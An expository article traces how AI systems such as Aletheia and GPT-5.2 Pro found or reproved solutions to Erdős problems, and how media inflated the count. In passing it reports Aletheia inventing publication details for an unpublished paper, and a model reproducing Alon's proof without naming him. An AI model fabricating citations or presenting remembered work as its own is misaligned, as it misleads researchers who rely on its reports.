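Finding existing solutions in the literature required little or no new mathematics. For #591, Aletheia only had to recognise the question as a special case of a theorem. The problem concerns the ordinal ω^(ω²). Ordinals describe orders that can continue after infinitely many items. The ordinal ω is the order of the list 1, 2, 3, …, and ω² is the order of infinitely many such lists placed one after another. The order ω^(ω²) is much longer than either.

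If you colour every pair of positions in this ordering red or blue, must there be either three positions whose pairs are all blue, or a set of positions whose pairs are all red and which has the same order type as the whole ordering?

The answer is yes for ω by Ramsey's theorem, and Chang proved that it is also yes for ω^ω. These are the first two ordinals of the form ω^(ω^β), with β equal to 0 and 1, and #591 is the case β = 2. UCSD's *Ordinal Ramsey*, a page on the older site for Erdős's graph problems, states Rene Schipperus's theorem that the answer is yes whenever β is a sum of at most two indecomposable ordinals. An ordinal is indecomposable if it cannot be written as a sum of two smaller ones. Since 1 is indecomposable and 2 = 1 + 1, the theorem covers #591.

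Aletheia cited Schipperus's 2010 paper and made this deduction. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 591* also credits Carl Darby, who proved the result independently but did not publish it. Aletheia correctly added that the statement becomes false if "three positions" is replaced by "five", but its proof was invalid. Darby had already recorded that result in 1999, and Jean Larson published it in 2000.

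Bloom's site also contained the answer to #591, at least by January 2026. Problem #118 is whether an order with the property for three positions must have it for every larger number. A copy of that page on primereboot gives ω^(ω²) as a counterexample because the property fails for five. It can be a counterexample only if it has the property for three, which is the question in #591.

### #705: a doctoral thesis

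Problem #705 is about graphs made by taking finitely many points in the plane and joining every pair exactly distance 1 apart. If joined points must have different colours, some of these graphs need four colours, and Aubrey de Grey found one in 2018 that needs five. Erdős asked whether there is a length *k* such that three colours are always enough if the graph has no loop shorter than *k*.

The answer is no. For any chosen length, Paul O'Donnell constructed a graph that needs four colours and has no loops shorter than that length. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 705* cites his 1999 doctoral thesis at Rutgers University, "High girth unit-distance graphs". He also published the construction in two journal papers in 2000.

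Aletheia cited the right result, then spent a sentence each on two obvious points, including that 4 ≤ 3 is a contradiction.

Specialists knew O'Donnell's work well. In *O'Donnell Earns His Doctorate*, a chapter of a book on colouring problems, Soifer (2024) calls the results "sensational" and says that Ron Graham, Erdős's frequent collaborator, thought so too. But a January 2026 copy of Bloom's entry on primereboot recorded only graphs whose shortest loop had up to five points. The entry cited O'Donnell for an earlier graph with 56 points and a shortest loop of four, so looking up his later work would probably have settled the problem.

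### #992 and #1105: answers by citation

In #992, we take an increasing sequence of whole numbers, multiply each by the same real number α, and keep only the part after the decimal point, which gives points between 0 and 1. The discrepancy of the first *N* points measures how unevenly they are spread. For example, with 100 points, an interval of length 0.3 should contain about 30. If it contains 38, the discrepancy is at least 8.

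Random points have a discrepancy of roughly √*N*. Erdős asked whether every such sequence does nearly as well for almost every α, with a discrepancy of at most √*N* times a factor that grows more slowly than any positive power of log *N*. István Berkes and Walter Philipp showed in 1994 that the answer is no. They found a sequence whose discrepancy, for almost every α, repeatedly reaches at least a constant times √(*N* log *N*), which exceeds Erdős's bound.

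Aletheia correctly cited "The size of trigonometric and Walsh series and uniform distribution mod 1" but explained at unnecessary length why it answered the question, and Feng and colleagues cut the explanation. The title does not mention discrepancy, though a specialist would recognise "uniform distribution" as the same subject.

In Problem #1105, every pair of *n* points is joined by a line. The problem is to find how many colours we can use on the lines without creating a "rainbow" copy of a given shape, meaning one whose lines all have different colours. To avoid a rainbow triangle, we can number the points from 1 to *n* and colour each line according to its higher-numbered end. This uses *n* − 1 colours, and in every triangle the two lines that meet at the highest-numbered point have the same colour.

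The problem includes proposed formulas for loops and paths. For loops of *k* points, the formula is ((*k* − 2)/2 + 1/(*k* − 1))*n*, up to a bounded error. For triangles this is about *n*, which matches the example. Juan José Montellano-Ballesteros and Víctor Neumann-Lara proved this formula in 2005 in "An anti-Ramsey theorem on cycles". "Anti-Ramsey" is the standard name for this kind of problem. Long-Tu Yuan proved the formula for paths in a paper posted online in 2021.

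Bloom's page already mentioned Yuan's paper, so Aletheia's useful contribution was the 2005 reference for loops. Aletheia also invented publication details for Yuan's paper, which no journal had published. The mathematical claim was correct, but anyone who copied the reference into a bibliography would have repeated the false details.

The October search probably missed #591, #705 and #992. All three were still listed as open in December, and they were presumably on the site at the time of the search, since Sawhney and Sellke's finds include problems with higher numbers. Problem #1105 may have been too new, since it had the highest number on the site at the end of October.

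Feng and colleagues also gave the 13 problems to Gemini Deep Think on its own, without Aletheia. Deep Think used the same base model and about twice the computation per problem, and it solved eight. The five it missed were #1040 and the four literature identifications described here. This suggests that search mattered more for these four than extra reasoning, but Aletheia also has a separate Verifier, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of search.

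### Finding out what was new

Feng and colleagues emphasize how hard it is to find out whether a solution already exists. A search for one has no natural end. Aletheia had apparently worked out eight of the 13 answers itself. By publication in January, earlier solutions to three of the eight had turned up, which left five that seemed new, and a week later the number fell to four.

The last change came from Wouter van Doorn, who had debated #1102 with Tao. The question concerns the powerful part of a number, which is what is left after removing every prime that divides it only once. For example, the powerful part of 360 = 2³ × 3² × 5 is 72. Erdős asked whether the powerful part of *n*(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2) can exceed *n*² by an arbitrarily large factor, and he asked a similar question about longer products.

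Aletheia used solutions of *x*² − 8*y*² = 1. If *n* = 8*y*², then *n* + 1 = *x*². Each of these numbers equals its own powerful part, so together they contribute a factor slightly larger than *n*² to the powerful part of *n*(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2). Aletheia then showed that one can choose *n* so that *n* + 2 is divisible by the square of an arbitrarily large prime. For example, *x* = 99 and *y* = 35 give 9,800, 9,801 and 9,802. Since 9,802 is divisible by 13², the powerful part of the product is more than 169 times *n*².

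After the paper appeared, van Doorn pointed out that #367 is almost the same question and that he had posted the same construction in a comment on its page on 20 November, twelve days before the run began. The team confirmed from Aletheia's logs that the agent had not opened that page while working on #935. The comment was also too recent to be in the model's training data. The team reclassified the answer as an independent rediscovery.

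Feng and colleagues regard their classification as an upper limit on how much is new, because someone may still find earlier solutions to the remaining four.

### #75: a correct answer to a misstated problem

Aletheia also used a published theorem to answer #75 correctly, but this answer is not among the 13. The problem is whether there is a graph that needs ℵ₁ colours in which, for every positive ε, every sufficiently large finite set of *n* points includes an independent set of more than *n*^(1−ε) points. Here ℵ₁ is the smallest infinity larger than that of the whole numbers.

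In 2020, Chris Lambie-Hanson published a theorem that gives graphs that need ℵ₁ colours but whose finite subgraphs need very few. Aletheia chose one in which any *n* points need at most log₂ log₂ *n* + 3 colours. Points of the same colour form an independent set, so the most common colour gives one with at least *n*/(log₂ log₂ *n* + 3) points. For *n* = 65,536, seven colours are enough, so the independent set has at least 9,363 points. For every positive ε, this bound exceeds *n*^(1−ε) once *n* is large enough.

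Another internal Google DeepMind model answered a stronger version, in which the independent set must contain a fixed share of the *n* points. The model used a "shift graph", whose points are pairs (*x*, *y*) with *x* before *y* in some ordered set. The graph joins (*x*, *y*) to (*y*, *z*).

Any *n* points of this graph include an independent set of at least *n*/4. If a coin toss assigns each element of the ordered set to group A or group B, then on average a quarter of the pairs have their first element in A and their second in B. No two of these pairs are joined, because their shared element would have to be in both groups. One step elsewhere in the model's proof was invalid, and the team repaired it by assuming the continuum hypothesis, a standard assumption about the sizes of infinite sets.

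The team then found essentially the same argument in a 1982 paper by Erdős, Hajnal and Szemerédi, the same paper GPT-5 had found for #750. They found it hard to tell from the logs whether their model had rediscovered the proof or reproduced it without credit.

This no longer mattered once outside experts told them that the question was misstated. Erdős had meant to ask for a graph with only ℵ₁ points that needs ℵ₁ colours. The shift graph in the model's proof has more points than that. Any ℵ₁ of its points can be coloured with no more colours than there are whole numbers, so removing the extra points leaves a graph that no longer needs ℵ₁ colours.

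Bloom had accurately copied the problem from a 1995 paper by Erdős that omitted the condition, so comparing the site with that source would not have revealed the error. Erdős had stated the problem correctly in the 1982 paper and in another paper from 1995.

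## December 2025 and January 2026: new AI proofs that turned out to be known already

Sawhney and Sellke had asked GPT-5 to find papers, but by December people were increasingly asking language models for proofs, and a different mistake became common. A model wrote a proof, someone announced that it had solved an open problem, and then a reader found an older solution. The proofs were usually correct, and some had been checked in Lean, but checking a proof, whether by hand or by computer, does not show whether the problem had already been solved.

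The same difficulty explains why Feng and colleagues at one stage counted nine new solutions by Aletheia but later reduced the count to four. They attributed every reduction to working out what was already in the literature, not to mathematical errors.

### #333: a theorem Erdős had forgotten

At Christmas, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price announced that GPT-5.2 Pro had solved #333. Barreto was at the University of Cambridge. Price was a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, according to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*. For a few hours, people thought this was the first Erdős problem AI had solved entirely by itself. Then a forum user called KoishiChan pointed out that the answer followed from a theorem published in 1977.

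Feng and colleagues call the announcement an honest oversight, and they corrected it quickly because Aletheia had found the reference earlier that month. They had not yet published their results, so Barreto and Price could not have known about them.

The problem concerns a set *A* of whole numbers with density zero, which means that its share of the numbers up to *N* tends to 0 as *N* grows. Erdős and Graham asked in 1980 whether there is always a much thinner set *B* such that every member of *A* is the sum of two members of *B*. The number of members of *B* up to *N*, divided by √*N*, must tend to 0.

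The scale √*N* is natural because *b* numbers have at most *b*(*b* + 1)/2 pairwise sums, so *B* needs roughly √(2*N*) members to produce every number up to *N*. Since *A* contains only a tiny share of those numbers, one might hope that far fewer members would be enough to produce *A*.

For the square numbers this is possible, as Erdős and Donald Newman proved in their 1977 paper, "Bases for sets of integers". Another theorem in the same paper shows that the squares are unusual. For almost all sets of *n* numbers between 1 and *N*, the set *B* needs at least *n*/log *N* or √*N*/2 members, whichever is smaller. A counting argument explains why:

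1. There are at most about *N*^*b* ways to choose *b* numbers up to *N*. If *b* is less than *n*/log *N*, this is less than *e*^*n*.
2. One choice of *B* has at most *b*² sums. If *b* is less than √*N*/2, that is less than a quarter of the numbers up to *N*, so fewer than one in 4^*n* of the sets with *n* members consist entirely of these sums.
3. All the possible choices of *B* together therefore handle a share of at most about (*e*/4)^*n*, or 0.68^*n*, which tends to 0 as *n* grows.

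The same counting shows that the answer to #333 is no. For each *N* in an extremely fast-growing sequence, it gives a set of about *N*^0.6 numbers between *N* and 2*N* that needs more than √*N*/2 members of *B*, because *N*^0.6/log *N* eventually exceeds √*N*. All of these sets combined form a set *A* of density zero, since *N*^0.6 is a vanishing share of *N*. But any *B* that produces *A* has more than √*N*/2 members up to 2*N* for infinitely many *N*, so it is not thin enough.

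Erdős printed the question now listed as Problem #333 three years after he published the theorem that answers it. He and Graham seem to have overlooked this, according to a January 2026 copy of the site's entry, *Problem #333*. A search limited to papers written after 1980, or to papers that cite the 1980 list, would have missed the theorem.

### #397: a question for school students

Problem #397 is about the central binomial coefficients *C*(*m*), where *C*(*m*) is the number of ways to choose *m* things from 2*m*. The values from *C*(1) to *C*(4) are 2, 6, 20 and 70. Erdős and Graham asked whether there are only finitely many ways for a product of some of these numbers to equal a product of others, with no number used twice.

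In January 2026 Neel Somani gave the problem to GPT-5.2 Pro, which found infinitely many solutions. Harmonic's AI system, Aristotle, translated the proof into Lean. eWeek's *GPT-5.2 Just Solved a 30-Year Math Problem* reported that Tao had accepted the proof, and contrasted it with the October episode, in which GPT-5 had only found existing literature.

For every whole number *k* from 3 upwards, the solution uses two sets:

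- {*k*, 2*k* − 2, 8*k*² − 8*k* + 2}
- {*k* − 1, 2*k*, 8*k*² − 8*k* + 1}

Multiplying the central binomial coefficients for the members of either set gives the same result. For *k* = 3 the sets are {3, 4, 50} and {2, 6, 49}. The products are too long to be worth writing out, but we can compare them in pairs using the formula *C*(*x*)/*C*(*x* − 1) = 4 − 2/*x*:

- *C*(3)/*C*(2) = 20/6 = 10/3
- *C*(4)/*C*(6) = 70/924 = 5/66
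- *C*(50)/*C*(49) = 4 − 2/50 = 99/25

The three fractions multiply to 1, so *C*(3) × *C*(4) × *C*(50) = *C*(2) × *C*(6) × *C*(49).

The large third pair corrects the mismatch left by the first two. In general, the first two fractions multiply to (2*k* − 1)²/((4*k* − 1)(4*k* − 3)). The reciprocal is 4 − 1/(2*k* − 1)², which equals 4 − 2/*x* when *x* is 2(2*k* − 1)², or 8*k*² − 8*k* + 2. The whole solution therefore takes only a few lines of algebra once someone has thought of it.

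Essentially the same question had appeared in 2012 as the third problem on the first day of China's selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. Feng and colleagues quote a poster on a problem-solving forum who considered the problem "too easy". Aletheia had produced the same two sets in December, before Somani's announcement, but the team gave up any claim to priority.

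### #1089: a remark in a four-page paper

In 1975 Erdős asked for an estimate of *g*(*d*, *n*), the smallest number of points in *d*-dimensional space that guarantees at least *n* different distances between them. In particular, he asked whether *g*(*d*, *n*)/*d*^(*n*−1) approaches a limit as *d* grows and *n* stays fixed.

Feng and colleagues give Aletheia's solution, which shows that *g*(*d*, *n*) lies between two nearly equal numbers. The solution is easiest to understand by considering the largest set with at most *s* = *n* − 1 distinct distances, since any larger set has at least *n*.

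The lower bound comes from the points whose *d* + 1 coordinates are all zeros and ones, with exactly *s* ones. The coordinates of each point add up to *s*, so the points lie in a *d*-dimensional slice of (*d* + 1)-dimensional space. If two different points both have ones in exactly *j* positions, the distance between them is √(2(*s* − *j*)). Since *j* can only be 0, 1, …, *s* − 1, there are at most *s* distances. The number of points is the number of ways to choose *s* positions out of *d* + 1.

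The upper bound comes from a theorem that Eiichi Bannai, Etsuko Bannai and Dennis Stanton published in 1983. They proved that a set with at most *s* distances has no more points than there are ways to choose *s* things from *d* + *s*.

For three distances in 100 dimensions, *s* is 2. The construction has 5,050 points and the theorem's upper bound is 5,151, so *g*(100, 3) is between 5,051 and 5,152, and *g*(100, 3)/100² is between about 0.505 and 0.515. As *d* increases, both bounds on this ratio approach 1/2. In general, the number of ways to choose *s* things from roughly *d* is close to *d*^*s*/*s*! for large *d*, so the limit is 1/(*n* − 1)! for every *n* ≥ 2.

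The team's experts eventually found the answer in a remark in a 1981 paper by Bannai and Bannai, the predecessor of the paper Aletheia had used. The two mathematicians seem not to have known that they were answering a question of Erdős's. Their four-page paper appeared in the first volume of *Combinatorica*, which also contains a list by Erdős of the combinatorial problems he would most like to see solved.

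### #659, #481, #897 and #1026

The older source for #659, a blog post, was not quite complete. Erdős asked in 1997 for *n* points in the plane with at most a constant times *n*/√(log *n*) distinct distances between them, such that any four of the points have at least three distinct distances between them.

Aletheia used a grid whose points are whole-number combinations of (1, 0) and (1/2, √7/2). Squared distances in this grid are whole numbers of the form *m*² + *mk* + 2*k*². A theorem that Paul Bernays proved in 1912 implies that the share of whole numbers up to *N* with this form falls like 1/√(log *N*), so the *n* grid points nearest the centre have few enough distinct distances between them.

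It remains to exclude any four points with only two distances between them. Such points can form only six kinds of shape:

- One is a trapezoid for which the ratio of the squared distances is irrational. It cannot occur in the grid, where squared distances are whole numbers.
- The other five contain a square or an equilateral triangle. Every triangle with corners in the grid has an area equal to a fraction times √7. An equilateral triangle whose squared side is a whole number has an area equal to a fraction times √3, and half a square has an area with no root in it at all, so neither fits.

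Adam Sheffer had published essentially the same result in a 2014 post, crediting the argument to himself and Ben Lund. They did not discuss the trapezoid, so the post does not strictly settle the problem, though the missing case takes one line. Benjamin Grayzel wrote up a full solution from a Gemini 3.0 response in January 2026, after Aletheia's run but before Feng and colleagues published.

Tao's wiki also lists #481 as a case in which an older solution was found after an AI proof. In this problem, we start with the number 1 and repeatedly apply rules from a fixed list, each of which multiplies by some *a* and adds some *b*. If the reciprocals of the multipliers add up to more than 1, must two different sequences of rules eventually give the same number? With the rules 2*x* + 1, 3*x* + 1 and 4*x* + 1, the reciprocals add up to 13/12, and two different sequences give 13 after two steps. The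 first rule followed by the third gives 1 → 3 → 13, and using the second rule twice gives 1 → 4 → 13.

The answer is yes, again by counting. We group the sequences of *k* rules by how often each rule appears. Every result in a group is at most the product of the multipliers times a factor that grows no faster than *k*. Dividing the number of sequences in each group by that product and adding over all groups gives the sum of the multipliers' reciprocals, all raised to the power *k*. This total grows exponentially, while the number of groups grows only like a power of *k*, so some group eventually has more sequences than there are whole numbers available to it. David Klarner had published a solution in 1982.

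The earlier source for #897, which concerns functions that turn products into sums, was a 1981 paper by Eduard Wirsing. Problem #1026 is about the largest sum one can guarantee from a rising or falling subsequence of a list of numbers. Feng and colleagues include it among the AI-assisted results first announced as new. Jonathan Tidor, Victor Wang and Ben Yang had proved the key statement in 2016: if *k*² different positive numbers add up to 1, some rising or falling subsequence adds up to at least 1/*k*.

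### #281: a known answer with a different proof

Somani also used GPT-5.2 Pro on #281. Hüseynzadə (2026) reported the result on 19 January in *Mathematicians confirm that GPT-5.2 Pro solves Erdös problem*. Tao called the result "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of AI solving an open problem, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*.

The problem concerns an infinite list of moduli. We pick one remainder for each modulus, and a number is covered if it leaves the chosen remainder for at least one modulus. Suppose the uncovered numbers have density zero whichever remainders we pick. Erdős and Graham asked whether, for any ε > 0, there must then be a *k* such that the first *k* moduli leave a share of less than ε uncovered, again for every choice of remainders.

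KoishiChan, who had also posted the correction to #333, found that two old theorems answer this. *GPT-5.2 Pro Independently Proves 45-Year Number Theory Conjecture* identifies them as a 1936 theorem of Harold Davenport and Erdős, and a theorem of Rogers that appeared in a 1966 book by Halberstam and Roth. They fit together as follows:

1. Pick remainder 0 for every modulus, so that the covered numbers are the multiples of the moduli. By the theorem of Davenport and Erdős, the share covered by the first *k* moduli approaches 100% as *k* grows. Some *k* therefore leaves less than ε uncovered.
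2. By Rogers's theorem, picking remainder 0 every time leaves the largest possible share uncovered. With the moduli 2 and 4, for example, it leaves half the numbers uncovered, whereas remainder 0 for 2 and remainder 1 for 4 leaves only a quarter.
3. The same *k* therefore works for every other choice of remainders.

As with #333, Erdős had helped prove one of the theorems himself, in this case 44 years before he asked the question. The answer had been available since 1966, but GPT-5.2 Pro used a different approach, and its proof may well have been new. Tao described it as "rather different" from earlier proofs, though he allowed that they might have influenced it. Feng and colleagues also treat the two solutions as distinct.

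### #728: no earlier solution, but close relatives

*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* calls #728 the first Erdős problem regarded as fully resolved by AI without human help. Barreto ran GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, which together produced the Lean proof. Unlike in the other cases, nobody has found an earlier paper that states the result.

The problem asks when *a*! × *b*! divides *n*! × (*a* + *b* − *n*)!, where *a* and *b* are both a fair share of *n* but neither is close to *n* itself. The theorem says that *a* + *b* − *n* can be as large as any chosen multiple of log *n*, for infinitely many *n*. The proof runs as follows:

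1. Put *n* = 2*m*, *b* = *m* and *a* = *m* + *k*, so that *a* + *b* − *n* = *k*. The condition then says that the number of ways to choose *k* things from *m* + *k* divides *C*(*m*). For *m* = 3 and *k* = 2, these numbers are 10 and 20.
2. Consider one prime *p* at a time. By Kummer's theorem, the number of times *p* divides *C*(*m*) is the number of carries when we add *m* to itself in base *p*. In binary, 3 is 11, and adding it to itself takes two carries, which matches 20 = 2² × 5.
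3. The number of times *p* divides the smaller quantity is at most the number of times it divides some single one of *m* + 1, …, *m* + *k*.
4. If *p* is greater than 2*k*, there are always enough carries. When *p*^*J* divides one of those numbers, the last *J* digits of *m* must all be large, and each of them forces a carry.
5. For smaller primes, most values of *m* have many large digits, and none of the next *k* numbers is divisible by an unusually high power of *p*. The exceptions for all these primes together are too few to include every *m* between *M* and 2*M*, so at least one *m* works.

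Carl Pomerance had used Kummer's theorem and the near-random behaviour of digits in the same way to prove that, for each fixed *k*, the number *m* + *k* divides *C*(*m*) for almost all *m*. In the new proof, *k* had to grow with *m*, and the divisor was different.

An even closer, older result came from a related exercise that Erdős had set in the journal *Elemente der Mathematik*. The published solutions showed that the whole product (*m* + 1)(*m* + 2)…(*m* + *k*) divides *C*(*m*) for almost all *m*, when *k* is a sufficiently small multiple of log *m*. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* describes this as close in spirit to the new argument. The older result implies the new theorem for small multiples of log *n*, because the divisor in step 1 is that product divided by *k*!. The AI proof extended the result to every multiple.

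Barreto, who also co-wrote the Google DeepMind study, stresses there that GPT-5.2 Pro's solutions to #728, #729, #401 and #205 closely follow earlier human arguments. In January, Tao saw the same pattern more widely. The solutions that AI found entirely by itself were short and mostly used a standard technique, and in many cases people later found a very similar existing result with a similar proof.

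### Rediscovered or remembered?

When an AI proof matches an older one, the model may have found it independently, or it may have learned the proof during training and reproduced it without citing a source. Feng and colleagues call the second possibility "subconscious plagiarism". They searched Aletheia's logs before classifying an answer as an independent rediscovery. For example, they confirmed that the agent had not opened Sheffer's blog post while working on #659.

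A log records the pages the agent opened and the reasoning it wrote down during one run. Training happens before the run and changes the model's numerical settings without recording the sources of what the model learns. The log therefore cannot rule out that the training data included Sheffer's post, or that a later text repeated its argument.

The suspicion of copying is strongest for #1089. Aletheia never opened the 1981 paper, but it repeatedly mentioned the 1983 sequel in its reasoning, and the sequel has almost the same title and two of the same authors. The team considers this a very likely case of subconscious plagiarism, even though it meets their definition of an independent rediscovery. For #397, the test question had been on a public forum since 2012. For #281, the AI proof took a different route from the known one, which is some evidence against copying.

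The best evidence that the model found a solution independently comes from #935, because van Doorn posted his solution after the model's training data ended. But the main idea, using the equation *x*² − 8*y*² = 1 to find consecutive numbers of the required kind, was already standard among experts, and the model could have learned it from many places.

It is hard to tell from the output alone whether a model reproduced a memorised proof or derived it independently. For the coding problem, GPT-5 gave Noga Alon's proof without naming him, but according to Bubeck and colleagues, it did not produce this proof on every attempt. On other attempts, it set up the problem correctly with the same kind of polynomials but obtained only a weaker bound of about (*n* − log *n*)/2. These weaker results don't rule out memory, because a model's answers vary enough between attempts that it may not reproduce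 a memorised proof every time.

Asking for the source worked better than asking for the proof. A later query led GPT-5 Pro to Alon's paper, "Graph-Codes", and the model cited the exact theorem. Guruswami and Gopalan already knew about the paper by then, so this was not a blind test, but the query contained neither Alon's name nor the paper's title.

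## February to June 2026: the count of about 100 problems and what it contains

On 12 February 2026, Joseph Howlett wrote in Scientific American that AI tools had helped move about 100 Erdős problems into the "solved" column since October. He took the figure from Tao's wiki page on AI contributions. Howlett wrote that most of the help was literature search. In many other cases, language models had combined known theorems into new or improved solutions, often in conversation with a mathematician. In at least two cases, a model had written, with little human input, an original proof for a previously unsolved problem.

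Howlett did not name those two cases, but "at least two" was cautious. Two weeks earlier, Feng and colleagues had reported two complete new solutions, #652 and #1051, and GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle had solved #728 in January. It is harder to confirm the total of about 100 or the claim that search was "the bulk" of the help.

### How the claim changed in shorter reports

The next morning, Semafor ran a three-paragraph summary of Howlett's article under a much stronger headline, *AI solves tens of unsolved math problems* (2026). Howlett had written that AI "helped transfer" problems from one column to another. Semafor wrote that AI "helped solve" around 100 problems, and left "helped" out of the headline. Weil had made the same slip in his October post, where "listed as open" became "previously unsolved".

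The summary mentioned literature search only as what AI had been used for "at first", so readers could not tell that Howlett thought it accounted for most of AI's help. It also described the results as existing solutions to "similar problems", although GPT-5 had found solutions to the listed problems themselves. It called all 1,179 problems on Bloom's site unproved, but 483 already had solutions. Semafor kept the figure of at least two original proofs, which a careful reader could have compared with the headline.

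Human Progress, a website that collects good news about living standards and technology, avoided these errors by quoting most of Howlett's paragraph word for word. Howlett's article also includes a comment from the mathematician Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, who said that "certain corners of the Internet" had "vastly overhyped" every individual result.

### Were there 100 changes of status?

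Bloom's site, Erdős Problems, labels finished problems "proved", "disproved" or, if they were resolved in some other way, "solved". These labels don't show whether a solution was new or whether AI had any part in it, so they can't be used to count the problems AI helped with.

The site's public database does give an upper limit, because AI cannot have helped with more changes of status than there were. Willems compares saved copies of the database and counts the changes month by month:

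| Month | Existing listings marked as solved | New listings added as already solved |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 28 | 7 |
| November 2025 | 3 | 0 |
| December 2025 | 21 | 9 |
| January 2026 | 28 | 8 |
| February 2026 | 8 | 0 |
| March 2026 | 8 | 1 |
| April 2026 | 22 | 11 |
| May 2026 | 19 | 0 |
| June 2026 | 3 | 0 |

From October to January, 80 listings changed to solved, and eight more did in all of February. These figures include problems that people solved, or looked up, without AI. Comparing saved copies can miss a change that someone reversed within a few days, but that is unlikely to account for the gap. So AI probably helped move well under 100 problems to "solved" by 12 February.

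Before September 2025 there were five or six changes a month, or about 22 in four months. Subtracting those 22 from the 80 changes leaves about 58 as a rough estimate of AI's share. Some of the 58 probably came from readers drawn in by the new comment function, but AI may have had a part in some of the 22.

Howlett's figure of about 100 may have come from counting problems on the wiki, where contributors also record partial results and Lean versions of known proofs, neither of which changes a problem's status. The site's solved total did rise by 97 from October to January, close to his figure, but that rise includes 24 problems that were already solved when Bloom added them and so were never listed as open.

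### How the wiki sorts contributions

The wiki has four lists of cases where AI did at least some of the mathematics. Which list an entry goes in depends on how much people contributed and whether anyone knew of comparable published work before or after the AI's attempt. Other lists cover supporting work, including literature search.

*From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics that Tao co-wrote, gives the number of entries in each list. The wiki has since stopped updating, and its latest data are from 30 June 2026.

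| Wiki list | Problems | Entries | What the list covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI standalone | 57 | 61 | AI work with little human involvement, and no comparable literature identified |
| AI alongside literature | 24 | 25 | AI work with little human involvement, where comparable literature turned up afterwards |
| AI building on literature | 37 | 38 | AI work with little human involvement, where people knew of comparable literature beforehand |
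| Human–AI collaboration | 116 | 132 | Work with significant human involvement, whether or not there was earlier literature |
| Literature search | 77 | 84 | AI-assisted searches for earlier or related work |
| Formalization | 184 | 185 | Translation of a proof or result into a language such as Lean |
| Rewriting | 9 | 10 | Help with the write-up |
| Computation | 3 | 3 | Help with calculations |

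There are more entries than problems because several people, or several AI systems, sometimes worked on the same problem. The same problem can also appear in more than one list. For example, #728 fits four of the descriptions:

- GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle produced the proof with little human help.
- An AI literature search in December had found no earlier solution.
- Aristotle wrote the proof in Lean.
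- Nat Sothanaphan, a software engineer and one of the most active people in the site's forum, had ChatGPT turn the Lean proof into a readable paper.

The "Problems" column adds up to 507, but only 140 listings changed to solved between October and June. Some of the difference comes from problems that appear in several lists, and the rest from entries that did not change a problem's status. According to Jiang and colleagues, the wiki mixes complete, partial, incorrect and unverified results. A Lean proof may also settle only a weaker version of the question, as nearly happened with #707.

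The formalization list is the longest, but it is a poor measure of new mathematics because a Lean proof can translate a decades-old argument. Such translations have become common. The figures from Willems imply that only about three of the site's 352 solved problems had a recorded Lean solution in September 2025. By 17 October 2026, 313 of 576 solved problems did. Another five problems had a Lean solution but still counted as unsolved, which can happen when nobody has reviewed the proof yet.

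The human–AI collaboration list covers very different amounts of AI work, any of which could be described as "solved with AI help". In January 2026, Tao described a range of cases. At one end were short proofs that AI had found alone, followed by improvements it made to existing solutions and longer exchanges in which it supplied a calculation or an important step. At the other end were difficult papers that people had written mostly by traditional means, using AI for code, references or pictures. Tao saw a trade-off in which results tended to be easier or less original when AI did more of the work.

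An entry should also move from "AI standalone" to "AI alongside literature" when a reader finds an older paper that matches the AI proof. Outside the wiki, such corrections spread slowly. In February, Feng and colleagues reduced the number of Aletheia's new solutions from five to four. Quanta Magazine used the corrected figure in August, but Jiang and colleagues still gave five in their survey, which covers work up to 20 October.

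### How much of the help was search

By the end of June, literature search accounted for 84 of the 340 entries in the wiki's first five lists, or about 25%. The collaboration list had 50% more problems than the search list.

The changes of status are less conclusive. The search list has 77 problems, equal to 55% of the 140 changes up to June, but it very likely includes some that did not move from open to solved because of a search, since a search can find related work without a solution. Sawhney and Sellke alone found partial progress on ten problems. If those ten are on the list, searches account for at most 67 changes, or 48%. The wiki also records searches that missed a published solution, such as those for #330 and #434, so the true share is probably lower.

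It is harder to say whether search was the bulk of the help in February. For search to account for most of 100 problems, it would have needed at least 51 successes by then, or two-thirds of all the problems on the June search list. That is possible, because searching was the main activity in October, and the easiest finds came first. But the published accounts up to that point identify only 17 complete finds by AI search:

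- #737 and #1008 in September
- the ten from Sawhney and Sellke's sweep
- five from Aletheia's run in December

This is a minimum, since anyone could report a find in the site's threads without writing a paper about it. The monthly figures also give some reason for doubt, because only 31 of the 80 changes came in October and November, and the other 49 came in December and January, when people were increasingly asking AI for proofs.

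Howlett's claim is easier to defend if it means that most of the answers were already in the literature, however they were found. When Tao announced the solution of #728 in January, he noted that in most earlier cases where AI had resolved an Erdős problem, people later found a solution in the literature. If we count those cases together with the solutions found directly by search, most of the answers that AI had found by February without much human help were probably already in the literature.

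Howlett may have combined the two himself. Aletheia wrote its own proof of #1089, and according to Feng and colleagues, their experts found the remark in a 1981 paper that solved the problem. Howlett wrote in Scientific American that Gemini had found the remark, and he gave #1089 as an example of AI's skill at searching. Under the wiki's definitions, #1089 is "AI alongside literature" and not a search find.

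In the June figures, AI had worked largely alone on 81 problems with no comparable result known beforehand. Comparable literature turned up later for 24 of them, or 30%. The proportion may still rise, because people have had the least time to find older proofs comparable to the newest ones. It is also approximate, since the lists can overlap and "comparable" does not have to mean identical.

Search became a smaller part of the total partly because AI got better at proofs. In May 2026 a Google DeepMind team reported that its most capable agent had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems that had already been stated in Lean, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. But Bloom told Quanta Magazine that until OpenAI disproved the unit distance conjecture that month, most new results had come from hobbyists and undergraduates using public models, which surprised him.

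People chose what to add to the wiki, and Jiang and colleagues point out that it does not give the number of attempts, so none of its figures is a success rate. We cannot tell from the 77 problems on the search list how often a search works, or from the 57 on the standalone list how often a model can prove something new.

### The problems and their earlier solutions

The table below lists 18 problems for which published accounts identify an earlier source. The last column shows whether AI pointed to the source or wrote a proof before the source was found.

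| Problem | Subject | Earlier source | Year | Found | How |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| #281 | Numbers not covered by a choice of remainders | Davenport and Erdős; Rogers | 1936; 1966 | January 2026 | AI proof, then search |
| #333 | Producing a sparse set from sums of two numbers | Erdős and Newman | 1977 | December 2025 | AI search; also AI proof, then search |
| #339 | Sums of different members of a basis | Hegyvári, Hennecart and Plagne | 2003 | October 2025 | AI search |
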